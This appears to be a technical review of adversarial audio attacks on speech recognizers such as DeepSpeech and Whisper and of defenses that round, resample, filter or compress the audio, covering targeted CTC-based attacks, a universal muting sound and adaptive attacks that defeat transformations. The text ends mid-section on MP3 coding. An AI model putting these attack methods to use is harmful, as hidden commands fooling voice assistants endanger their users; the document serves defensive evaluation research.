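# Compression, Resampling and Filtering as Defenses of Speech Recognition against Adversarial Audio

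## How speech recognizers are attacked, and the idea of altering the audio first

A speech recognizer turns recorded speech into text for voice assistants, dictation programs and captioning services. An attacker who can edit a recording can often change the transcript by adding a faint signal, called an adversarial perturbation, computed for that purpose. A person who plays the file hears the original sentence, perhaps with a little hiss, but the recognizer transcribes words that nobody said.

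Some defenses change the recording before it reaches the recognizer. The defender might round, resample or filter the waveform, pass it through a codec such as MP3, or replace it with speech rebuilt from a compact description. Any such operation is called an input transformation, written g, and the recognizer transcribes g(x) instead of the recording x. The defender hopes that g preserves the speech but destroys the perturbation.

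### From waveform to text

Digital speech is a list of numbers. A converter measures the microphone signal at regular intervals, usually 16,000 times a second for speech recognition, and stores each measurement (a sample) as a 16-bit integer between -32,768 and 32,767. At that rate, three seconds of speech produce 48,000 samples, which can represent frequencies up to 8,000 Hz, half the sampling rate. Much software divides the samples by 32,768 so that they lie between -1 and 1, which only changes the units.

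Many recognizers do not hand these numbers straight to a neural network. They first compute spectral features, a table of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. Whisper, a recognizer from OpenAI that Radford and colleagues introduced in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), cuts the audio into windows of 25 milliseconds and starts a new one every 10, so each window holds 400 samples and overlaps its neighbours. A Fourier transform splits the window into frequencies, and the squared magnitudes give the power at each. Eighty triangular filters then add up the power in 80 bands, and the logarithm of each sum goes into the table. In the notation of *A Temporal-Envelope Frontend with Learnable Per-Channel Energy Normalization for Whisper-Based Children's ASR* (2026), band n of window m holds

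$$F_n(m) = \log\Big(\sum_k H_n(k)\,\big|\mathrm{DFT}\{x_m\}(k)\big|^2\Big),$$

where $x_m$ is the windowed audio and $H_n(k)$ the weight of filter n at frequency k. The filter centres sit at equal steps on the Mel scale, mel(f) = 2595 log₁₀(1 + f/700), which roughly follows how people hear pitch. Low frequencies therefore get most of the attention: the bottom 1,000 Hz is an eighth of the range but takes about 35 percent of the bands. The table also drops the phase, meaning the exact timing of each frequency's wave inside the window.

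A network turns the table into text. In Whisper, an encoder reads the features and a decoder writes the transcript piece by piece. Much of the research on audio defenses used Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, an older system, as its target. DeepSpeech computes 50 frames of features a second, and for each frame a recurrent network outputs a probability for every letter, the space and a special "blank" symbol. A search procedure then picks the most likely string. This frame-by-frame design is still in use, as one of five decoder types among the open-source models that *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) listed as of March 2026.

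Every step from audio samples to letter probabilities has a usable derivative, so anyone who has the network's weights can compute the gradient. The gradient gives how much, and in which direction, an error measure changes when each audio sample changes slightly. Developers use gradients to adjust the weights during training, but an attacker leaves the weights fixed and adjusts the audio instead.

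### The basic targeted attack

Most later work builds on the form that Carlini and Wagner (2018) gave this idea in *Audio Adversarial Examples*. Their attack is targeted. They start from a recording x and a phrase t chosen by the attacker, and look for a perturbation δ such that x + δ sounds like x but the recognizer transcribes it as exactly t. An untargeted attack only has to make the transcript wrong, which Carlini and Wagner considered of little use to an adversary if the only result is a typo.

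The attack needs a number for how far the recognizer's output is from t. That is awkward for speech, because a three-second clip has 150 frames, the phrase may have 20 characters, and nobody has specified which frame should carry which letter. DeepSpeech's developers faced the same problem in training and used the CTC loss (connectionist temporal classification), which adds up every possible way of spreading the phrase over the frames. A sequence of frame labels counts as a spelling of the phrase if it yields the phrase after two operations, first merging repeated neighbours and then deleting blanks. So "a a b blank blank b" spells "abb". The probability of one sequence is the product of its frame probabilities, the probability of the phrase is the sum over all sequences that spell it, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that sum:

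$$\text{CTC-Loss}(f(x),t) = -\log \sum_{\pi \in \Pi(t)} \prod_i f(x)^i_{\pi_i}.$$

Here $f(x)^i_{\pi_i}$ is the probability that the network assigns in frame i to the label of sequence π in that frame, and Π(t) is the set of sequences that spell t. In a two-frame clip, three sequences spell the target "a": "a a", "a blank" and "blank a". If the network gives "a" a probability of 0.5 and the blank 0.4 in both frames, the sum is 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.65 and the loss is about 0.43. A perturbation that raises "a" to 0.9 and reduces the blank to 0.05 in both frames lowers the loss to about 0.11.

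Carlini and Wagner then solve

$$\text{minimize } \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \text{CTC-Loss}(f(x+\delta),t) \quad \text{subject to } \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau.$$

The first term keeps the perturbation small, the second pulls the transcript toward the target, and c balances the two. The cap τ limits how loud the perturbation can be relative to the speech. The attack starts with a high cap and follows the gradient for up to 5,000 steps. When the recognizer outputs the target phrase, the attack lowers the cap and continues until it finds no further solution.

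They tried this on 100 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection, with ten wrong transcripts for each, and it succeeded every time. The perturbations averaged 31 decibels below the speech, which they compare to the gap between a quiet room's background noise and a person talking. The 95 percent interval ran from -45 to -15 dB, though, and at -15 dB the perturbation peaks at about 18 percent of the speech peak, which is hard to call inaudible. Making DeepSpeech transcribe nothing took a perturbation below -45 dB, while making it transcribe classical music as chosen sentences took a louder one, at about -20 dB. One perturbation took roughly an hour to compute on a single graphics card.

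The result has limits that matter for judging defenses. Carlini and Wagner had DeepSpeech's weights and fed the altered files to it directly. Their perturbations stopped working when played through a loudspeaker and recorded again, and each was made for a single recording. Later attackers removed that last restriction for some goals. *Muting Whisper* (2024) describes a 0.64-second sound that can be placed in front of any recording to make Whisper end its transcript before writing anything. *GhostPrefix* (2026) reports a success rate above 97 percent for this sound.

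### Error rates and loudness

Researchers score transcripts by word error rate (WER). They count the substitutions S, deletions D and insertions I that separate a transcript from a reference text of N words, and compute

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}.$$

If the speaker said "turn off the kitchen light" and the recognizer wrote "turn on the light", there is one substitution and one deletion in five words, a word error rate (WER) of 40 percent. The character error rate (CER) is calculated the same way, using letters instead of words. The denominator varies between papers. *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018) divides by the length of the reference, so a transcript much longer than the reference can score above 100 percent. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) divides by the length of the longer text, which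 caps the CER at 100 percent. A low error rate is good for the defender if the reference is what the speaker said, but good for the attacker if it is the target phrase.

Papers usually measure the size of a perturbation by its L-infinity bound, the largest change allowed to any single sample. Some give the bound on the 16-bit scale and others as a fraction of full scale. Multiplying the fraction by 32,768 converts it to the 16-bit scale, so a bound of 0.005 is about 164, and the bound of 0.02 in *Muting Whisper* is about 655.

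A fixed bound is easier to hear under a whisper than under a shout, so many papers also report relative loudness, the peak of the perturbation against the peak of the speech:

$$\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) = 20\log_{10}\frac{\max_i|\delta_i|}{\max_i|x_i|}.$$

A more negative value means a quieter perturbation relative to the speech. Halving the perturbation's amplitude lowers the value by about 6 dB, and dividing it by ten lowers it by 20 dB. A perturbation that peaks at 164 measures -40 dB against speech that peaks at 16,384, and about -28 dB against softer speech that peaks at 4,096. Because the formula uses only peaks, a single click and a steady hiss with the same peak get the same score. The signal-to-noise ratio, which *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) uses, compares total energy instead and has the opposite sign, so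 the two figures are not interchangeable.

The relative loudness of adversarial perturbations is hard to compare between papers. Carlini and Wagner reported a mean of -31 dB against an undefended DeepSpeech. With the same kind of attack, Yang and colleagues got about -36 dB and Hussain and colleagues got -45 dB. The last two papers used a few stock target phrases, while Carlini and Wagner drew transcripts at random, which may explain part of the gap. A 14 dB difference between baselines is large enough to hide the effect of many defenses, so the increase in loudness that a defense forces on an attacker has to be measured from the undefended figure in the same paper.

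### Why altering the audio might help

Input transformations could work as a defense because the attack leaves its perturbation only just strong enough. The optimizer keeps lowering the cap on the perturbation's loudness until the target phrase would be lost. Carlini and Wagner found that random noise too weak to change the transcripts of ordinary recordings made their adversarial recordings lose the target phrase. Ordinary speech withstands far more alteration, because a vowel lasts for many frames and spreads its energy over several bands, and the words around it help to identify it. Telephone lines long cut off everything above roughly 3,400 Hz, and callers still understood each other.

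The weakness in this reasoning is that the perturbation is fragile because the attacker wants it to be quiet. An attacker who expects a transformation can make the perturbation somewhat louder to gain some margin against it. How much louder it must be has to be found by experiment, and it varies greatly between transformations.

Recent papers still treat altering the audio as a defense. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) suggests using a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, against attacks that cut Whisper's transcripts short. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) lists audio preprocessing and consistency checks among the main existing defenses for recognizers like Whisper.

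Defenders use transformations in two ways. A recovery defense transcribes only g(x), to recover the speaker's words. A detection defense transcribes both x and g(x) and raises an alarm when the two transcripts differ by more than some threshold. Hussain and colleagues built WaveGuard as a detection defense that measures the difference with CER. They reasoned that the transformation should barely change the transcript of a clean recording but greatly change that of an adversarial one.

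A transformation can expose an attack without recovering the speaker's words. In one example, the speaker says "he did find it soon after dawn and not far from the sand pits", and the attack makes the recognizer hear "hey google cancel my medical appointment". After filtering, the transcript reads "he hated the loggal cly anticone not a particle of appointment". Nobody could reconstruct the original sentence from this, but it differs enough from the command to reveal the attack. Detection requires running the recognizer twice, and a flagged recording yields an alarm but no transcript. Researchers usually score detectors by AUC, the chance that a random adversarial recording looks more suspicious than a random clean one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

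The two uses also set the attacker different tasks. Against recovery, only one transcript matters: the recognizer must output t when it hears g(x + δ), and what it would make of the untransformed file is irrelevant. Against detection, both transcripts have to come out as t, or close enough to each other to stay under the threshold. Hussain and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

$$\text{minimize } c\,\|\delta\|_2^2 + c_1\,\ell(x+\delta,t) + c_2\,\ell(g(x+\delta),t) \quad \text{subject to } \|\delta\|_\infty < \varepsilon,$$

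where ℓ is the CTC loss, ε the L-infinity bound, and c, c₁ and c₂ are weights. Dropping the middle term leaves the attack on a recovery defense. With it, a single perturbation has to satisfy two conditions at once, and they argue that this is harder in speech than in image classification, where only one label has to match.

### What the attacker knows

A test of a defense must specify what the attacker knows about the recognizer and, separately, about the defense. In a white-box setting, the attacker has the recognizer's weights and can compute its gradients. In a black-box setting, the attacker can at most send queries and see the outputs. A non-adaptive attack targets the recognizer alone, and the experimenter applies the transformation afterwards. An adaptive attack takes the transformation into account, as in the formula above.

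Only an adaptive evaluation can support a claim that a defense is secure, because the claim means that no attack within the stated limits gets past the defense. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call a non-adaptive evaluation "of very limited utility". Perturbations made without knowledge of the defense are a poor sample of the attacks within those limits. They make input transformations look especially strong, since an attacker who doesn't expect a transformation has no reason to make a perturbation that can survive one. The defender can't count on secrecy either. Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows the method (Kerckhoffs' principle), and MP3 compression is widely known. A defender may fairly keep secret something easy to replace, such as random numbers drawn afresh for every recording. A non-adaptive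 test is still useful as a first filter, because a defense that fails it can be dropped. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) similarly concludes that chatbot defenses tested only against fixed sets of attacks should not count as robust.

An adaptive test can also mislead if the attack is weak. Some transformations, such as rounding, give the attacker no useful gradient, and an attack that fails for that reason is weak evidence that the defense works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, introduced a workaround that replaces the missing gradient with that of a similar, smoother function. Other tests mislead because of simpler mistakes in the attack. Yang and colleagues proposed a detector that transcribes the first part of a recording separately and compares the result with the start of the full transcript. It reached an AUC of about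 0.93 against ordinary attacks and about 0.87 against their own adaptive attack, with the cutting point drawn at random, and they concluded that it remained effective.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues suspected that the attack was flawed because it sometimes failed even with no limit on loudness. An attacker free to drown out the speaker must eventually succeed. Their own version pushed the full recording and its first quarter, first half and first three quarters toward the matching parts of the target phrase, and it fooled both the recognizer and the detector every time. Since success is guaranteed without a limit, they reported how large the perturbation had to be. The median peak was 41 on the 16-bit scale without the detector and 46 with it, a difference of about 1 dB.

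## Rounding, resampling and filtering the waveform

The input transformations that require the least computation work directly on the audio samples. They need no training data or second neural network, and engineers have used them for decades to store and clean up sound. On a server processor, Hussain and colleagues measured about 0.001 seconds to round a recording, 0.035 to filter it and 0.15 to resample it, while DeepSpeech needed 2.5 seconds to transcribe it. A defender can also apply these transformations without knowing anything about the attack. *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (2025), which covers systems that recognize who is speaking, still lists rounding, smoothing, downsampling and filtering among the defenses for that situation.

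### Rounding each sample

Quantization replaces every sample with the nearest multiple of a chosen step q:

$$g(x)_i = q\cdot\mathrm{round}(x_i/q).$$

Rounding each sample to the nearest multiple of a step q discards the remainder, which is at most q/2. With a step of 256 on the 16-bit scale, about 256 of the 65,536 possible values remain, so a 16-bit recording effectively becomes an 8-bit one. The rounding is meant to remove a perturbation of a few dozen units along with the remainder.

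Rounding each sample to the nearest multiple of q removes an attacker's change only if the changed sample still rounds to the same multiple. With q = 256, a sample of 1,000 rounds to 1,024 (4 × 256). So does every input between 896 and 1,152, which are the midpoints between 1,024 and the neighbouring multiples, 768 and 1,280. If the attacker lowers the sample by 50, to 950, the recognizer still receives 1,024. If the attacker lowers it by 105, to 895, the recognizer receives 768, so rounding has enlarged a change of 105 to one of 256.

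Over a whole recording, these two effects roughly cancel. If the samples fall evenly within their steps, a change of size d, smaller than q, pushes a share d/q of them across a boundary, and each of those moves by q. The average change in the output is (d/q) × q = d, the size of the attacker's change. For a change of 50 and a step of 256, about one sample in five jumps by 256 and the rest do not move. Rounding therefore adds noise to the perturbation but does not shrink it on average. The noise has a standard deviation of √(d(q − d)), or about 100 in this example, twice the size of the perturbation. But the recognizer computes each row of its feature table from hundreds of samples, so some of the noise averages out.

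The calculation fails in quiet passages. Where the sum of speech and perturbation stays within 128 of zero, rounding to multiples of 256 replaces both with silence. This affects soft consonants and the ends of words most.

### Lowering the sampling rate and restoring it

Downsampling from 16 to 8 kHz keeps every second sample, and interpolation then fills the gaps because the recognizer takes 16,000 samples a second. A recording at 8,000 samples a second can represent frequencies only up to 4,000 Hz, so downsampling removes the higher ones. These make up half of the frequency range but only about a quarter of the bands in a Mel-scale feature table.

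Proper downsampling to 8 kHz starts with a low-pass filter that removes the content above 4 kHz before any sample is dropped. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025), a paper on shielding conversations from automatic eavesdropping, describes filtering, then dropping samples, then interpolating. Without the filter, the high frequencies fold down to lower ones. When the new sampling rate is r, a tone at a frequency f between r/2 and r reappears at r − f, so a 6 kHz tone appears at 8 − 6 = 2 kHz.

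Keeping every second sample of a 16 kHz recording without filtering it first makes a 6 kHz tone identical to a 2 kHz tone. Before downsampling, the 6 kHz tone repeats the values 1, -0.71, 0, 0.71, -1, 0.71, 0, -0.71, and the 2 kHz tone repeats 1, 0.71, 0, -0.71, -1, -0.71, 0, 0.71. Every second value of either is 1, 0, -1, 0. A defender who skips the filter therefore moves the upper part of the perturbation into the middle of the speech band, along with the hiss of every "s". This may still spoil the attack, since the attacker computed the perturbation for different frequencies, but it does not remove the perturbation.

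Interpolation also alters the signal. If the program fills each gap with the average of the two neighbouring samples, a 2 kHz tone keeps 85 percent of its strength, and a copy appears at 6 kHz with 15 percent of the original strength.

Yang and colleagues justified downsampling by sampling theory, under which a recording loses no quality if it contains no frequencies above half the new rate. Speech recorded at 16 kHz doesn't meet that condition at 8 kHz, because "s" and "f" have much of their energy above 4 kHz. Telephone callers can understand speech without those frequencies, but a recognizer trained on full-band speech may not be able to.

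### Smoothing and filtering

Average smoothing replaces each sample with the mean of a short window around it. With h neighbours on each side,

$$g(x)_i = \frac{1}{2h+1}\sum_{j=-h}^{h} x_{i+j}.$$

Averaging each sample with its neighbours cancels fast oscillations and mostly keeps slow ones, so it acts as a crude low-pass filter whose effect depends on the window length. With three neighbours on each side, the window is seven samples long, which is less than half a millisecond at a 16 kHz sampling rate. A 1 kHz tone then keeps 72 percent of its amplitude and a 3 kHz tone keeps 21 percent. A tone at 2,286 Hz, whose period is exactly seven samples, disappears, even though vowels need frequencies in that region.

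Median smoothing takes the middle value of the window instead. If seven neighbouring samples are 10, 12, 11, 300, 13, 14 and 12, their mean is 53 but their median is 12. The median deletes an isolated spike, while the mean spreads it over its neighbours. The median also leaves a steady rise or fall unchanged. Like the mean, however, it flattens any fast oscillation, and some speech sounds consist almost entirely of fast oscillations.

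Filters work on frequencies directly. A low-pass filter keeps what lies below a cutoff, a high-pass filter what lies above, and a band-pass filter combines the two. No practical filter cuts off sharply. The Butterworth filter in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* multiplies a frequency f by the gain

$$|H(f)| = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(f/f_c)^{2n}}},$$

where $f_c$ is the cutoff and the order n sets how steeply the gain falls. With a cutoff of 6.5 kHz and n = 5, a component at 4 kHz passes almost untouched, one at 6.5 kHz keeps 71 percent of its strength and one at 7.5 kHz still keeps 44 percent.

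Hussain and colleagues used shelf filters, which weaken a range of frequencies instead of removing it. They set the cutoffs for each recording from C, the median over time of the spectral centroid (the average frequency weighted by strength). The filters turn down everything above 1.5 × C and below 0.1 × C with a gain setting of -30, which leaves about 3 percent of the amplitude if the unit is decibels. If C is 1,500 Hz, the band from 150 to 2,250 Hz would be unchanged.

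Averaging and filtering with fixed settings are linear operations, so g(x + δ) = g(x) + g(δ). A filter therefore has the same effect on the perturbation δ whatever the speech x is. It removes the part of δ outside the band it keeps and leaves the rest unchanged. The basic attack does not force the perturbation into the high frequencies, so filtering them out stops the attack only if it needs something there.

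### The tests of 2018

Yang and colleagues ran the best-known early comparison. They tested four defenses against three attacks designed without knowledge of any defense. The first three were rounding to multiples of 256, median smoothing with K = 4 (by their definition, the sample and three neighbours on each side) and downsampling from 16 to 8 kHz. The fourth was an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its input through a narrow middle layer.

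The first attack targets a classifier that only has to tell apart ten spoken commands, such as "yes", "left" and "stop", from Speech Commands, a collection of 65,000 one-second recordings. It uses a genetic algorithm, which scores a set of slightly altered recordings by how strongly the classifier favours the attacker's word and builds the next set from the best. Yang and colleagues ran it for 500 rounds, kept every change within 5 units, and made 50 adversarial recordings for each task. Without a defense, 84 percent succeeded. Rounding cut that to 2.1 percent, median smoothing to 2.7 and downsampling to 3.2. Rounding lowered accuracy on clean commands only slightly, from 89.2 to 89.0 percent.

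These figures make the defense look stronger than it is. With a rounding step of 256, a change of 5 units alters the rounded value of only about one sample in fifty, so this is an easy test of rounding. In many cases, rounding removed the attacker's word without restoring the speaker's. It returned 63.8 percent of the adversarial recordings to the right command and left roughly a third with some other wrong one. Yang and colleagues note that a transformation that simply destroyed the audio would cut the attack's success rate to about 10 percent, the rate of random guessing among ten words. They were discussing the autoencoder, which cut it to 8.2 percent.

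The second attack, CommanderSong, hides voice commands in popular songs so that Kaldi, an open-source recognizer, picks them up. Its creators had not released their code, so they supplied 25 finished recordings. Kaldi recognized the hidden command in all 25 before any transformation, in one after either rounding or median smoothing, and in two after downsampling. With so few files, the difference between one and two is not meaningful.

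Sentences proved harder. Here Yang and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech, with 50 recordings from LibriSpeech, a corpus of audiobook readings, and 50 from Common Voice. To compare the transformations they computed two effectiveness ratios from the error rates:

$$R_{\text{clean}} = \frac{\mathrm{WER}(g(x))}{\mathrm{WER}(x)}, \qquad R_{\text{adv}} = \frac{\mathrm{WER}(g(x+\delta))}{\mathrm{WER}(x+\delta)}.$$

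All four error rates compare the transcript with what the speaker said. A clean ratio near 1 means the transformation did not harm recognition of ordinary speech. An adversarial ratio well below 1 means the transformation recovered some of the original words. The table gives word error rates in percent, with the ratios in brackets.

| Transformation | LibriSpeech, clean | LibriSpeech, attacked | Common Voice, clean | Common Voice, attacked |
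|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.05 | 102.8 | 27.5 | 95.9 |
| Rounding, q = 256 | 3.5 (1.13) | 29.1 (0.28) | 42.9 (1.56) | 70.7 (0.74) |
| Median smoothing | 3.6 (1.18) | 35.1 (0.34) | 27.0 (0.98) | 73.6 (0.77) |
| Downsampling to 8 kHz | 11.8 (3.87) | 41.2 (0.40) | 31.2 (1.13) | 69.6 (0.73) |
| Autoencoder | 30.0 (9.84) | 99.4 (0.97) | 57.6 (2.09) | 76.5 (0.80) |

The ratios are hard to compare across datasets because the baseline error rates differ. Downsampling has a clean ratio of 3.87 on LibriSpeech, where it raised the error rate from 3.05 to 11.8 percent, or nearly nine more wrong words in a hundred. Rounding has a clean ratio of only 1.56 on Common Voice, yet it added 15 wrong words in a hundred, because DeepSpeech's error rate there was already 27.5 percent. Perfect recovery would give an adversarial ratio of 3.05/102.8 = 0.03 on LibriSpeech but 27.5/95.9 = 0.29 on Common Voice.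 A ratio of 0.73 on Common Voice is still poor, though less so than it would be on LibriSpeech.

Recovery was partial in every case. The best result, rounding on LibriSpeech, left 29 percent of the words wrong, against 3.5 percent for clean recordings rounded the same way. Yang and colleagues suspect that a command classifier relies on local features, while a transcript depends on how the sound develops over time. The number of correct outputs each task requires probably contributes too. The classifier has to pick one word out of ten, and once the perturbation is disrupted, the original word often scores highest. A transcript needs dozens of correct letters, and because the perturbation altered every frame, what remains of it can still cause scattered errors after it no longer produces the target phrase.

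Part of the recovery came from DeepSpeech's language model, which favors likely word sequences. When Yang and colleagues switched it off, the error rate on attacked LibriSpeech recordings rose from 29.1 to 48.6 percent with rounding and from 35.1 to 57.9 percent with median smoothing. They also tried adaptive attacks, which defeated all three simple operations at least nine times in ten.

### How strong to make the transformation

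A stronger transformation disrupts more of the perturbation but also damages the speech more. Yang and colleagues showed this on LibriSpeech with different rounding steps, q. At q = 128, clean speech was nearly unharmed, with a word error rate of 3.2 percent, but the rate on attacked recordings was still 49.7 percent. At 256 the rates were 3.5 and 29.1 percent. At 512 the rate on attacked recordings fell a little further, to 25.1 percent, but the rate on clean speech rose sharply to 12.0 percent. At 1,024 both rates rose, to 30.7 percent on clean speech and 36.6 percent on attacked speech, and most of the errors came from the defense.

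No setting worked well on Common Voice. Even a step of 128 raised the clean error rate from 27.5 to 34.4 percent, and no step brought the error rate on attacked recordings below 68.5 percent. Volunteers record Common Voice on their own microphones, often softly or in noisy rooms, and a fixed step removes much more from a soft voice than from a loud one. Any single value of q applied to all callers would do some kind of damage.

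Detection tolerates harsher settings than recovery because the defender does not need a correct transcript. Hussain and colleagues found that their detector worked best at intermediate settings, with an AUC of at least 0.99 against Carlini and Wagner's attack at 6 bits per sample and a rate of 6,000 samples a second. Six bits give 64 levels, or a step of 1,024 on the 16-bit scale if the levels are evenly spaced. At that step, Yang and colleagues found that 62 percent of the words in clean Common Voice recordings were transcribed wrongly, so it would be too coarse for recovery.

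The right strength also depends on how strong the attack is. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a system that identifies which of ten people is speaking, with 99.8 percent accuracy on clean recordings. The paper's version of a Carlini and Wagner attack has a confidence setting. At 0 the attack stops as soon as the system names the wrong person, and at higher values it continues until the wrong person leads by a margin. The attacker did not know about the defenses. Average smoothing restored the right speaker in 96.8 percent of cases at confidence 0, 20.1 percent at 20 and none at 50. Downsampling's success rate fell from 77.2 to 39.3 to 0.7 percent. Rounding's fell less, from 86.8 to 84.9 to 49.9 percent, but rounding also lowered accuracy on clean recordings to 86.8 percent.

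Raising the attack's confidence made the perturbation louder. The signal-to-noise ratio fell from 53 dB at confidence 0 to 42 dB at confidence 20 and 30 dB at confidence 50. Even at 42 dB, the speech has more than ten thousand times the energy of the perturbation, and average smoothing already failed in four out of five cases. These percentages are for speaker identification, so they do not carry over to transcription, but attackers there probably also benefit from strengthening the perturbation after it first succeeds.

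### Tests on newer recognizers

DeepSpeech is a weak recognizer by current standards, and its brittleness may have made the attacks look more effective and the defenses more damaging than they would be on a stronger system. Researchers have since tried the same operations on Whisper and on commercial services.

*Whisper Smarter, not Harder* tested them on tiny.en, one of the smallest Whisper models, against the short sound that silences the transcript. The sound peaked at about 164 on the 16-bit scale. The first defense was mu-law quantization, an old telephone method that uses fine steps for quiet samples and coarse steps for loud ones:

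$$\mu(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\,\frac{\ln(1+255\,|x|)}{\ln 256}.$$

Mu-law quantization to 256 levels had no effect. Whisper returned an empty transcript for every attacked recording, with or without it. The quantization steps are too fine to disturb the adversarial sound, which peaks at 164 units. They measure about 6 units near zero and about 1,400 near full scale, but no more than about 13 at the level of this sound.

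The low-pass filter did better, but its effect varied erratically with the cutoff. Whisper returned nothing for 99.5 percent of the attacked recordings with a cutoff of 7.5 kHz, but for only 35 percent at 7 kHz, the best result. The share rose again at lower cutoffs, which remove more of the sound, to 55.5 percent at 6 kHz and 68.5 percent at 5.5 kHz. According to the paper, this suggests that the attack relies on frequencies around 6.5 to 7 kHz. That would explain why a cutoff of 7.5 kHz fails but not why one of 5.5 kHz does worse than 7 kHz. The paper also warns that most experiments were run only once, so the low share at 7 kHz may be specific to one particular sound. It is hard to judge how much the filter harms recognition of clean speech, since the model got about 57 percent of the words wrong even without attack or filter.

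*Beyond Waveform Robustness* applied a low-pass filter to Whisper-small, a larger model, and tested it on LibriSpeech against five attacks that alter the waveform. All five are untargeted and were computed on Whisper-small itself, without accounting for the filter. PGD follows the gradient in small steps within an L-infinity bound. MI-FGSM adds momentum across steps, and VMI-FGSM also uses gradients at nearby points. Both changes are meant to produce perturbations that also work on other models. SlothSpeech is designed to make the recognizer write needlessly long output. The table gives word error rates in percent.

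| Attack | No filter | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75 | 6.45 |
| PGD | 61.06 | 16.28 |
| MI-FGSM | 77.65 | 39.24 |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.84 | 42.04 |
| SlothSpeech | 39.50 | 14.88 |
| Muting Whisper | 99.52 | 7.52 |

The filter worsened recognition of clean speech by less than two points, much less than downsampling had for DeepSpeech. It also removed almost all of the silencing sound's effect, whereas the smaller study had at best reduced the silenced share to a third. The two studies may have used different models, sounds and filters, and neither result establishes how well the defense would work in general.

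PGD lost most of its effect, but the two attacks built to work across models still made Whisper miss around 40 percent of the words. A perturbation meant to work on an unknown recognizer can't rely on the fine details of one model, and such a perturbation also seems to withstand filtering better. On AISHELL-1, a Mandarin corpus, the filter gave less protection and did more harm to clean speech. It raised the character error rate on clean speech from 6.3 to 10.0 percent, and the rate under MI-FGSM was still 51.7 percent.

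The attack in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) computes a perturbation that pushes the internal representations of several speech models away from those of the clean recording. The paper tests whether the perturbation transfers to recognizers whose weights the attack never used. For one of them, VibeVoice-ASR, the word error rate rose from 1.4 percent on clean English recordings to 103.9 percent on attacked ones. Resampling lowered it to 55.8 percent, band-pass filtering to 71.1 percent and quantization to 73.4 percent, all still too high for usable transcripts.

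As a control, the same transformations were applied to recordings with random noise at a comparable level. The error rate was 3.9 percent without any transformation, 5.3 percent after resampling and 3.0 percent after quantization, so neither does much harm by itself. Band-pass filtering raised the rate to 20.3 percent, so a good part of its 71.1 percent may be damage from the filter.

The evidence conflicts on a different perturbation, AudioShield, which alters a caller's speech so that an eavesdropper's recognizer cannot transcribe it. Here the eavesdropper is the defender. *Whispering Under the Eaves*, which introduced AudioShield, tested average smoothing with one to three neighbours on each side, and downsampling to 14, 12 and 10 kHz, on the commercial recognizers of Google, Amazon, iFlytek and Alibaba. Word error rates stayed between 84 and 92 percent, and on iFlytek's recognizer they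 rose from 85 percent at 14 kHz to 92 percent at 10 kHz. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that resampling cut the error rate AudioShield caused on VibeVoice-ASR from 51 to 16 percent, and quantization cut it to 15 percent.

Part of the conflict may come from the settings. Downsampling to 10 kHz keeps the frequencies below 5 kHz, which are most of what a recognizer uses, and a window of three to seven samples is short. The recognizers and the speech differed too. AudioShield also alters the recording heavily. Zhang and colleagues measured a signal-to-noise ratio of about -2.4 dB, so the difference between the altered and the original recording has more energy than the speech. Listeners in the developers' study rated the quality of AudioShield's audio at 2.9 out of 5.

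## MP3, AAC and other lossy codecs

Unlike a filter with fixed settings, a lossy codec adjusts to the sound, selecting many times a second which parts to store precisely and which to store coarsely or drop. Its encoder turns the recording into a compact file, and its decoder turns the file back into audio that resembles the original but doesn't match it sample for sample. To use a codec as an input transformation, the defender encodes and decodes the recording, then gives the decoded audio to the recognizer.

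Speech with 16,000 samples a second and 16 bits per sample takes 256 kbps. A codec running at 8 kbps uses a 32nd of that, or half a bit per sample, and one running at 24 kbps uses about an 11th. Codecs achieve part of this reduction without losing information, because sound is repetitive and the decoder can restore the repetition. They achieve the rest by discarding information, and the defense relies on this loss.

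### How MP3 and AAC encode

*MP3 and AAC Explained* (Brandenburg, 1999) describes an MP3 encoder that splits sound into 32 equal frequency bands with a bank of filters, then splits each band into 18 with the modified discrete cosine transform (MDCT). Every block of 576 samples becomes 576 numbers, called coefficients, one for each narrow band. At a sampling rate of 16 kHz, a block lasts 36 milliseconds and each coefficient covers about 14 Hz. For sudden sounds, the encoder switches to 192 wider bands, which track changes over time more closely (DSPRelated, *MPEG Layer III Filter*).

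In parallel, the encoder estimates what a listener could hear. A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking. Brandenburg, Faller and colleagues give the usual rules of thumb in *Perceptual Coding of High-Quality Digital Audio*. Noise in the same hearing band as a pure tone must be about 30 dB weaker to go unnoticed, or 3 percent of the tone's amplitude. If the louder sound is noisy, 6 dB is enough, or half the amplitude. The hiss of an "s" can therefore hide much more noise than a vowel can. A hearing band is about 70 Hz wide at the lowest frequencies and a quarter of an octave wide at higher ones, or around 350 Hz at 2 kHz. The encoder uses such rules to compute a masking threshold for each group of coefficients, the level that added noise may reach without becoming audible.

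The encoder then rounds the coefficients. Leaving aside a power law that codes large values more coarsely, the decoder gets back

$$\hat{X}_k = \Delta_b\cdot\mathrm{round}(X_k/\Delta_b),$$

where $X_k$ is a coefficient and $\Delta_b$ the step size in its band b. This is the same rounding that a defender can apply to samples, except that here the step differs between bands and changes from block to block.

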